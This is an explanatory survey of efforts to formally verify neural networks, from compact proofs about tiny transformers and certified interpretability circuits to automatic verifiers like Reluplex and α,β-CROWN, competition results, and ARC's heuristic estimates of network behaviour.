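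In 2025 Tegmark predicted that Signal would be the first formally verified messaging app. Cryspen, a company that has verified parts of Signal's code, described proofs of only the core of one new component in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, and said verification of the full codebase was "still some distance away". In April 2026 the joint project was still asking volunteers for specifications and proofs. Even a complete proof of the protocol and its code wouldn't protect someone whose phone an attacker already controls.

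In this project, AI agents can write the proofs and Lean checks them, but people write the specifications.

### Why a theorem is an easier target

Three months after the Vero results, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that AI can produce and organise proofs far larger than any software project has needed. It is about 13 times as long as all the seL4 proofs combined. At seL4's original ratio of 27 lines of proof to one line of code, 17 million lines would be enough for some 630,000 lines of C. This estimate is rough, because the two proofs use different languages and verification effort grows faster than program size. Still, the length of a proof is no longer a good reason to think that nobody could verify a large system.

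The Riemann proof had an advantage that a proof of safety would lack. It had to establish a single statement, that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one line. The statement has meant the same thing since 1859, and mathematicians know many of its consequences, so they would probably notice if a formal version were too weak. It also doesn't have to match anything outside mathematics.

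By comparison, a rule that an AI assistant must never reveal a company's confidential information requires someone to define which information is confidential, who may see it, and whether a strong hint counts as revealing it, and the answers change whenever an employee changes jobs.

The amount people have to read also differs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about AI-proved mathematics, notes that a reader who wants to check what Lean verified has 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages. The projects in Vero averaged about 63 specifications each, and were small programs compared with a commercial AI product.

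AI has made more progress on programs and proofs than on the other steps in the 2023 proposal. Humans still do most of the work of writing specifications, though AI can draft them and find contradictions.

### What carries over from the network

Vericoding also doesn't transfer the network's own abilities into the program, which the proposal requires. In a vericoding task, the specification already describes the desired behaviour, and the model supplies a method and a proof. For example, one benchmark task defined a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. GPT-5 wrote a program that keeps the latest four numbers and updates them, then proved it correct. The program contains some of GPT-5's knowledge of programming, but none of its knowledge of medicine, law or French.

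This may be enough for many uses. Tegmark points out that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio on board to steer. Society could get a lot of value from verified tools without giving the networks that wrote them a role in important decisions. However, the approach works best for jobs with exact goals, and critics object that verified tools can't replace a general AI system.

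Tegmark's answer to the missing step is the conjecture that more intelligent systems can export a larger share of what they know. The rising success rates in vericoding don't test it, because the specifications come from outside the model. Tegmark's talk didn't propose a test, but researchers could run one by asking models of increasing ability to write ordinary programs for tasks that they perform well without an exact definition, such as recognising sarcasm. If a model scores m on new examples, its program scores p and guessing scores g, the exported share is

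e = (p − g) / (m − g).

Suppose guessing scores 50% on a task. If a model scores 90% and writes a program that scores 60%, the program achieves a quarter of the model's improvement over guessing. If a stronger model scores 95% and its program scores 80%, that share rises to two thirds. If the conjecture is right, the share should rise in this way across many tasks as models get stronger.

A program could score perfectly by containing a copy of the network's weights, so the researchers would have to limit its size and forbid it to call another model. They would also have to check that it was easier to prove things about the programs than about the networks. A model might also write a good program by recalling published methods instead of drawing on its own skill. To prevent this, the researchers could invent hidden rules, train models on tasks that follow them, and then ask the models to write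 the rules as code. If the share rose for tasks with short rules but stayed low for tasks like sarcasm, that would mean more intelligence helps models turn compact algorithms into code, but not the scattered knowledge that makes up much of a language model.

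## A small transformer proved accurate from an account of how it works

Researchers can keep a trained network, instead of replacing it with a verified program, and use an account of how it works to prove something about its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for very small transformers that pick out the largest of a few whole numbers. They wanted compact proofs, which are much shorter than checking every input, and measured how much a proof could still guarantee as it got shorter.

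In the main experiment, each network reads four numbers between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights and ran each one on every input. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of inputs correctly. Four numbers was the longest input the researchers could test exhaustively. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs.

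### How the network finds the largest number

Each network has 8,320 weights in seven matrices. E holds a list of 32 values for each number from 0 to 63, and P holds a similar list for each of the four positions. The network adds the list for a number to the list for its position. An attention head then collects information from all four positions into the last one. Q and K determine how strongly the head attends to each number, V and O determine what it collects, and U converts the result into 64 scores. These networks have one layer, one head and no MLPs, which are components that process each position separately. Large language models have MLPs and many layers, each with many heads.

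Leaving position aside, if the last number is q, its attention score for a number t is

s(q, t) = e_q Q Kᵀ e_tᵀ / √32,

where e_q and e_t are the rows of E for q and t. Each number's share of the attention is exp(s) divided by the total of exp(s) over all four numbers.

Because there is only one layer, researchers can multiply the matrices together to get three tables, each 64 by 64:

- The attention table, EQKᵀEᵀ, gives the attention each possible last number pays to each number.
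- The copying table, EVOU, gives the effect of attending to a number on the score of each answer.
- The direct table, EU, gives the effect of the last number on the scores when it bypasses the attention head.

The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, and the entries in each row rise with the size of the number. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The largest entries in the copying table are on the diagonal. Attending to 50 raises the score of the answer 50 by about 22 more than it raises the score of a typical other answer. This pattern does not hold for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of such small numbers. Entries in the direct table are only about 2.5 in size. Position also hardly matters. When the researchers removed its effect on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

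So the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. Given 12, 31, 50 and 7, almost all its attention goes to 50. A harder input is 49, 50, 49 and 49, where the 50 gets 53.4% of the attention and the three 49s share the other 46.6%. With typical table entries, the answer 50 then beats 49 by only 22 × (0.534 − 0.466), or about 1.5. A typical entry in the direct table is larger than that, so a proof can't leave out the direct table just because its entries are small.

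### Fewer cases and weaker guarantees

Each theorem states that a network answers at least a share b of all inputs correctly. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that the proof has two parts: a program that calculates b from the weights, and a pen-and-paper argument that b is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs.

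The longest proof runs the network on every input. It takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works.

A much shorter proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To see why this is enough, suppose the largest number is m and consider a wrong answer w. Let d(t) be the amount by which attending to t favours m over w, and let r be the amount by which the direct table favours m over w. The network prefers m to w if the average of d(t), weighted by attention, plus r is positive. Multiplying by the total of exp(s) turns this condition into

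Σ c(t) > 0, where c(t) = exp(s(q, t)) × (d(t) + r).

Each number now contributes a separate term. For the input 12, 31, 50, 7, the sum is c(12) + c(31) + c(50) + c(7), which is halfway between the sums for 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7. If the network scores 50 above w on both of those inputs, it must also do so on the original one. The proof handles position by assuming the least favourable order.

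This cuts the work to about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 95.3% on average, because any input whose answer can't be proved right is counted as wrong. That allows for about 790,000 wrong answers, whereas a typical network gives about 13,000. The reduction in work grows quickly with the length of the input. According to the formula for the computation this proof needs, going from four numbers to 20 would multiply that computation by about 25, while the number of possible inputs would grow by a factor of 64¹⁶.

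Even shorter proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers. They use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size and very little on the last number. They can then treat all numbers well below the largest as one case, assuming that the copying table does the worst it could for any of them. The best proof of this kind guarantees an accuracy of 70.2%.

That figure depends partly on a tighter way of adding bounds. Suppose a total is f + g. In one case f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1, while in another f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. The total is never below 9, but bounding f and g separately gives a lower bound of only 0 + (−1) = −1. If the proof first moves g's average in each case into f, then f becomes 10 in both cases, the remainder of g is never below −1, and the bound is 9. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

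| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Unexplained values | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | Nothing | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | The three tables | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | Attention depends mainly on size | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Attention table reduced to its main pattern | Its rows are nearly identical | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
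| Same, with a cheaper bound on the rest of the table | The same | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The last two proofs don't save any operations on a network this small, but the number of operations they need grows more slowly as the network gets larger. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each of the 151 networks: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the shorter kind. They trained another 604 networks to test the approach on inputs of different lengths, covering four lengths in total.

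These guarantees apply to the trained weights themselves and cover every possible input. But they assume that all inputs are equally likely, and no proof assistant has checked the pen-and-paper part of the proof. They also concern only average accuracy. Gross told Filan that the same method could give some inputs more weight, or try to show that no bad input exists, because it already divides the inputs into cases and finds the worst result in each. The bounds might then be much worse.

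### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues concluded that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding. To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, they counted the values someone would still have to look up after accepting everything the proof assumes about the network's structure. With no assumptions, that person would have to look up 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about 1.1 billion values. Someone who knows about the three tables needs only their 12,288 entries and a few more for position. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained.

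This correlation is partly built into the measure, since a proof that considers fewer cases usually has fewer values to look up. More convincing evidence comes from the part of the proof that the researchers couldn't shorten. They found no efficient way to bound the copying table without multiplying out its matrices, and they didn't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers so reliably using lists of only 32 values. They also learned from the proofs that the direct path hardly depends on the last number, because replacing every row of the direct table with the average row barely changed the bound.

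The researchers also found that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Several proofs treat all the rows of the attention table as identical, and these proofs generally guaranteed more accuracy in networks where this was closer to the truth. The researchers measured closeness by how many times stronger the main pattern in the table was than the next strongest. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in this ratio went with a guarantee about 2 percentage points higher, relative to the true accuracy. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in that guarantee between networks.

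*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, treats compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. But the guaranteed accuracy also depends on how well someone writes the proof. In one strategy, a better method of bounding the less important part of the attention table raised the guarantee from 28.4% to 67.5%. In another, a similar improvement for the direct table raised it from about 57 of 16.8 million inputs to 63.3% of them. Neither improvement changed the explanation of the network. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence that an explanation is right, but a loose bound may only mean that nobody has found the best proof.

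### Compounding structureless errors

Parts of the network that do almost nothing account for much of the accuracy that the short proofs lose. The main pattern in the attention table is about 620 times stronger than the next one, and the rest looks like random noise. Gross told Filan that removing this noise probably makes the network slightly more accurate. But the proof has to show that the noise never changes an answer, and the noise has no pattern that would make this easy.

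Suppose the correct answer scores 4 points higher than the next-best answer, and 100 small unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1 from that lead. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their total is typically about 1, so the answer is safe. A proof based only on the size of each term must allow for all 100 having the same sign. They could then reduce the lead by 10, so the proof fails.

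The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. Suppose there are 100 errors of size 0.1, and at each step every new error is a sum of the 100 old ones, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. With random signs, the typical error stays at about 0.1 however many steps there are, but the worst case grows tenfold each time, to 1, then 10, then 100. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention table separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The resulting guarantee was vacuous, meaning too weak to be useful.

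Adding up the terms of a single sum shows that they cancel. For the attention table, this means multiplying out the matrices, which the shortest proofs are meant to avoid. That is feasible in a network this small, and even in larger ones, but MLPs make it much harder because the way errors combine then depends on the input. Gross also gave Filan an example from geometry. Long lists of random numbers, treated as directions in space, are almost always nearly at right angles to one another. Confirming this for a given collection requires comparing every pair, and Gross said that doing it faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

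Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. One response, which Gross said some researchers were already trying, is to train the network further so that the noise shrinks. Another is to give up on proof and accept an estimate that lets errors cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, favours such estimates. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal".

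### Modular addition and rearrangements

The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP, but language models do. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed the MLP in a network trained on modular addition, which here means adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. The researchers who discovered that such networks use angles had treated the MLP as a black box. This MLP has 512 neurons. Each applies a rule called ReLU, which outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

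Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve. If a and b are the numbers to add and c is a possible answer, the area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Here k is 2π/59 times a whole number, such as 12. The area is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, much as a student might estimate an area on graph paper, and the network adds up the rectangles.

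The researchers could then bound the error without running the network on any input. The part of the curve that matters for the bound never has a slope steeper than 2, so its height differs from a rectangle's by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron measured that height. For the network they studied most closely, this gave a bound of 48% to 70% of the average size of the area, depending on k. The real error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose partly because the curve runs above a rectangle in some places and below it in others. These errors largely cancel, but the proof adds up their sizes.

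In 100 of 151 networks trained on this task, each neuron's input and output shared the same main value of k, which is a central part of the explanation. The bound applies only to the MLP's estimate of the area, not to how often the network adds correctly. A computer could check all 3,481 pairs of numbers in moments, so the result matters mainly because it shows that a compact proof can handle an MLP.

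Compact proofs can also help settle disagreements about how a network works. Two earlier teams gave different explanations of networks that combine rearrangements, for example by working out the result of shuffling five objects in one way and then another. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn one of these explanations, based on families of related rearrangements called cosets, into a proof. For every network they tried, the proof guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%.

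They then found a structure that both groups had missed. In an idealised version of the network, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. If the idealised network gets one pair of rearrangements right, it gets all 14,400 pairs right, so one run is enough to check it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the correct answer's lead is larger than that bound, the real network must also be right.

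Of 100 networks, 45 received an accuracy guarantee of at least 95%, and the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. About half the networks received a guarantee of 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many worked differently from the researchers' explanation. Among the 55 networks without these differences, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

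The earlier test of the coset explanation had been less revealing. Researchers changed parts of a network and observed how its behaviour changed. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a network that couldn't have worked as the explanation claimed, the results still supported the same conclusion. But they caution that the explanation's failure to produce a useful bound isn't strong evidence against it, because there is no fixed procedure for turning an explanation into a proof.

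### Attempts on language models

Researchers have since tried to extend these ideas to language models, but none of the attempts below gives a useful guarantee about a whole model's performance.

The largest models appear in work by Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, which covers three language models, one of them with about 3 billion weights. The method replaces each block of a model with a stand-in and issues a certificate recording how closely the two agree. A theorem checked in Lean then limits the difference between the two complete models:

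total difference ≤ Σ εᵢ × (Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … ),

where εᵢ is the largest error in block i and each L is the most by which a later block can magnify a difference. If 20 later blocks could each double a difference, an error of 0.001 could grow to more than 1,000.

The theorem requires each εᵢ to hold for every input, but Andric measured it only on a chosen set of prompts. The certificates therefore guarantee nothing about other prompts. The stand-ins were also copies of the original weights, so the experiments didn't test whether an explanation of a block could replace it.

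Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds that extend beyond the inputs they tried, though not far. They studied simpler networks that interpretability researchers train to imitate one layer of a language model. These networks describe the layer's activity as a combination of a few features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. In one example, rewording a request about culturing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture.

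Ladner and Althoff adapted general-purpose neural network verifiers to prove a bound on how far the imitation could depart from the real layer when someone swapped words in a sentence for synonyms. In GPT-2, an older language model, the bound grew in later layers, to the point where they doubted that the features still meant much. Deliberate attacks on the imitations also found larger errors in later layers, so the growth wasn't just a weakness of the proofs. Retraining one imitation with the proof in mind reduced the bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive the rewording, but not the rest. Part of the difficulty may come from the model itself, since changing one word to a synonym altered its prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

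The verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so the researchers had to build the set separately at each layer from recorded activity. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves statements about attention that hold only for small changes to a single input.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross also worked on, is the most direct successor to the work on small transformers. Until then, people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. The paper shows how to build a proof from any crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers using one list of features. The proof follows individual features through the model rather than individual inputs. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer can magnify it, then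 adds any new error.

Some of the new error arises because a neuron in an MLP can respond to several features at once, so its response isn't the sum of its responses to each. The researchers reduced this error by training the crosscoder to describe each neuron's input mainly with one feature. The strongest feature's share of the input rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity almost as well as before. They tested the method mainly on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous. They expect that extending the method to frontier models will generally make the proofs longer.

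## Automatic verifiers, from aircraft collision avoidance to circuits

Unlike compact proofs, which start from someone's account of how a network works, an automatic verifier can be used even on networks that nobody understands, provided they are small enough. It takes a network's weights, a region of possible inputs and a property, and searches the region for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If it shows that the region contains no counterexamples, it has proved the property there.

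### Collision advice for drones

Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a look-up table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of a prototype of these networks. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every combination of distance, angle and speed.

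Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 neurons that use the ReLU rule, which turns negative inputs into 0. It takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

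Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that such networks should have. One is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone. This property applies when the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more. At those speeds the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, so a network with this property avoids an obvious mistake but may still warn too late.

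### Bounds and cases

A network with two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x) and y = h₁ − h₂.

The output y is always 0, because the two neurons always agree. The simplest verifiers track only the range of each number. They find that h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so y could be as low as 0 − 1 or as high as 1 − 0. The resulting range, [−1, 1], is correct but much too wide, because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" through severe overestimates, although they work well in practice.

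A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least x/2. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 1/2 for every x, and the range shrinks to [−1/2, 1/2]. With 0 as the lower line instead of x/2, the upper bound on y would be (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 and is no better than before. Modern verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound.

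To get the exact answer, the verifier also has to split the problem at x = 0. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. If x is positive, both output x, so y = x − x = 0. Splitting alone wouldn't help, because a verifier that tracks only ranges would still find that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1 when x is positive.

In a larger network, a neuron is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Once the verifier assumes a sign for each undecided neuron's input, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But n undecided neurons have 2ⁿ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network are undecided. Many combinations are impossible. In the small example, if h₁ is on, x must be positive, which also settles h₂, so the verifier has two cases to check instead of four. How often one neuron settles another depends on the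 network.

Katz and colleagues proved that no verifier can be fast on every network unless a famous family of logic puzzles also has a fast solution. In these puzzles, each of many clauses names three yes-or-no conditions, and at least one of the three must hold. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up these values for all the clauses, and its output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Verifying networks is therefore NP-complete, like the puzzles themselves, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is always fast.

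Their own verifier, Reluplex, puts off splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, by letting a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

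Reluplex proved six of the ten properties on every network they applied to, including the head-on property, which took about 11 minutes per network. It proved another property on 41 of the 45 networks, but those proofs took almost 110 hours in total, and it ran out of time on the other four.

Reluplex also ran out of time on a rule that one network should never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The rule was hard to verify because it covered every angle and the full range of distances and speeds.

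The two remaining properties were false. The counterexample to one was an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining. The other property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

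None of these results proves that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. Such a proof would require a world model of how aircraft move and respond, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work.

### The state of the art in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. The field has held an annual competition since 2020, with every tool run on hardware of equal cost. In the latest one, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, often in a few seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

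The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two techniques from the small example. It computes straight-line bounds for a region. If they are too loose to settle the question, it splits the region into cases and computes bounds for each, using a graphics processor to handle many cases at once. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions concerned two tiny networks that classify sentences, and without those questions its share was 90.9%.

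| Networks | Weights | Time limit per question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
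| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

These shares depend heavily on how people chose the questions. The designers of several benchmarks removed the easy ones, so a typical question about the same network might be easier. A network's size alone doesn't determine difficulty either. When the region is small enough, most neurons in even a large network keep the same sign throughout it, and few cases remain to check. Some of the VGG16 questions, for example, allow changes to only one pixel.

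The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, and they were much harder for the winner to verify than their size would suggest. They have two or three layers, and their designers had already simplified them to make verification easier. A language model with a trillion weights would be about 13 million times as large as these transformers and 7,000 times as large as VGG16.

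Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 of the transformer properties. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have done very well. They warn that the benchmark may not expose verifiers that give wrong answers. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

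One weakness of these guarantees is that most of the tools don't supply a proof that an independent checker could examine, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

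Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers analyze an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the network that runs on a computer rounds at every step. The two networks can give different outputs near the boundary between two answers, so a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the real one.

### What robustness leaves out

Most of the competition's questions concern local robustness. A network is robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same answer for every input x′ that satisfies

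|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i.

For a photograph, this means that nobody can change the answer by slightly altering the pixels. That is worth proving because attackers can often fool an ordinary network with changes too small for a person to notice. But a robust network can still give wrong or harmful answers. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, and a chatbot that reliably explained how to make a weapon would be robust too.

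A proof of local robustness also covers only the surroundings of one input, so a proof about one photograph doesn't apply to another. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing the outputs of two copies of a network on neighbouring inputs. This doubles the number of neurons, and the inputs are no longer limited to a small region. They managed it only for small networks.

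Even local robustness usually requires giving up some accuracy. Developers can train image classifiers to be easier to verify, and the competition included some of the best of these. On a standard set of small photographs, one such classifier was right on 83.5%, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both right and robust on 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar classifier was right on only 57.2% of the photographs and could be proved both right and robust on 35.5%.

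The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. Researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether the classifier gives the same verdict everywhere in the box. It did in 418 of the 1,080 cases. The proofs cover the classifier, which has a single hidden layer, but not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

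Verifiers can prove properties much closer to safety when safety has an exact definition. One set of questions in the competition asks whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and another asks whether a controller can keep a system within safe limits from every permitted starting state. Both include a model of how the system moves, with two to six numbers describing its state. The winner answered all 92 of these questions. But the model of the drone's motion is a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so whether the proof holds for those equations depends on how accurate the approximation is.

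### Circuits with a certificate

Researchers have also begun to use verifiers to check claims about how networks work. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually fix everything outside it at values such as zero or an average, and see whether the circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network on a sample of inputs. The outputs could still differ on an input just outside the sample.

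Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a proof. They place the full network and a copy of the circuit side by side and feed both the same input, which makes them a single larger network. A verifier then tries to prove that

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z in a continuous region around some chosen examples. To find a circuit, their software starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. If the verifier can still prove the inequality without that component, it stays out.

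They tested this with α,β-CROWN on image networks like those used in the competition. The components were single neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the other images. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. They found 100 circuits for each type of image with each method, then checked how many stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Average size, sampling | Within tolerance, sampling | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
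|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits stayed within the tolerance, as the method requires. The more informative result is that the ordinary circuits often failed, even though they were only slightly smaller. Sampling took less than a second on average, so certification would greatly slow down researchers who need many circuits quickly.

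Hadad and colleagues also addressed the choice of constant values for components outside the circuit, which critics consider arbitrary. In a second experiment, the verifier had to prove that the circuit stayed close to the network for all values the other components could have when the input was in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter test. The certified circuits were about the same size, but took up to 90 minutes each.

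A certified circuit may still contain parts it doesn't need. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three components are 1, and two of those components always have the same value. Those two cancel out, so removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three. The researchers proved that this can't happen if adding components to an adequate circuit never makes it inadequate, and they gave conditions on the regions that ensure this. Even then, a completely different circuit might be smaller, and finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general.

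The certificate guarantees that a circuit behaves like the network, but someone still has to work out what the circuit does. That means studying 20 filters instead of a whole network. Anything they prove about the circuit also holds for the network, within the tolerance. If one of the circuit's scores never exceeds 5 in the region and δ is 0.1, the network's score never exceeds 5.1 there.

This doesn't yet offer a way to verify larger networks. To certify the circuit, the verifier must analyse the full network and the copy together, which is harder than analysing the network alone. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, and expect their method to extend to larger networks only as verifiers do.

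## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights without a proof

Structureless errors can ruin a proof even when they almost certainly cancel, so researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) work on mechanistic estimates instead of proofs. They try to deduce from a network's weights how often it will do something, without running it on sample inputs.

### Presuming independence

The parts of a network can interact in ways unrelated to the behaviour being explained. Researchers have to allow for the worst case when they write a proof, but not when they make an estimate. They can then assume that unexplained terms are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

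ARC's Michael Winer illustrates this with number theory. Some whole numbers, such as 6 = 2 × 3, have an even number of prime factors, and others, such as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, have an odd number. None of this is random, but if each number up to N behaved like a separate coin flip, about half would have an even number of prime factors, with a typical imbalance of around √N, or about 32,000 for the first billion numbers. Mathematicians believed this estimate for more than a century without a proof. When Winer wrote in June 2026, it was known only to follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved that November.

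Presumptions like this can also be wrong, in which case the estimate has to change. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, instead of allowing for every structure that might exist. It tried this on the small transformer that picks out the largest of a few numbers. Gabriel Wu, then a visiting researcher, roughly followed the proof that considers three numbers at a time, but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

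The drawback is that an estimate can be too high or too low. If a network's accuracy is estimated at 95% rather than proved to be at least 95%, the true figure could be lower, and nobody has proved a limit on how much lower.

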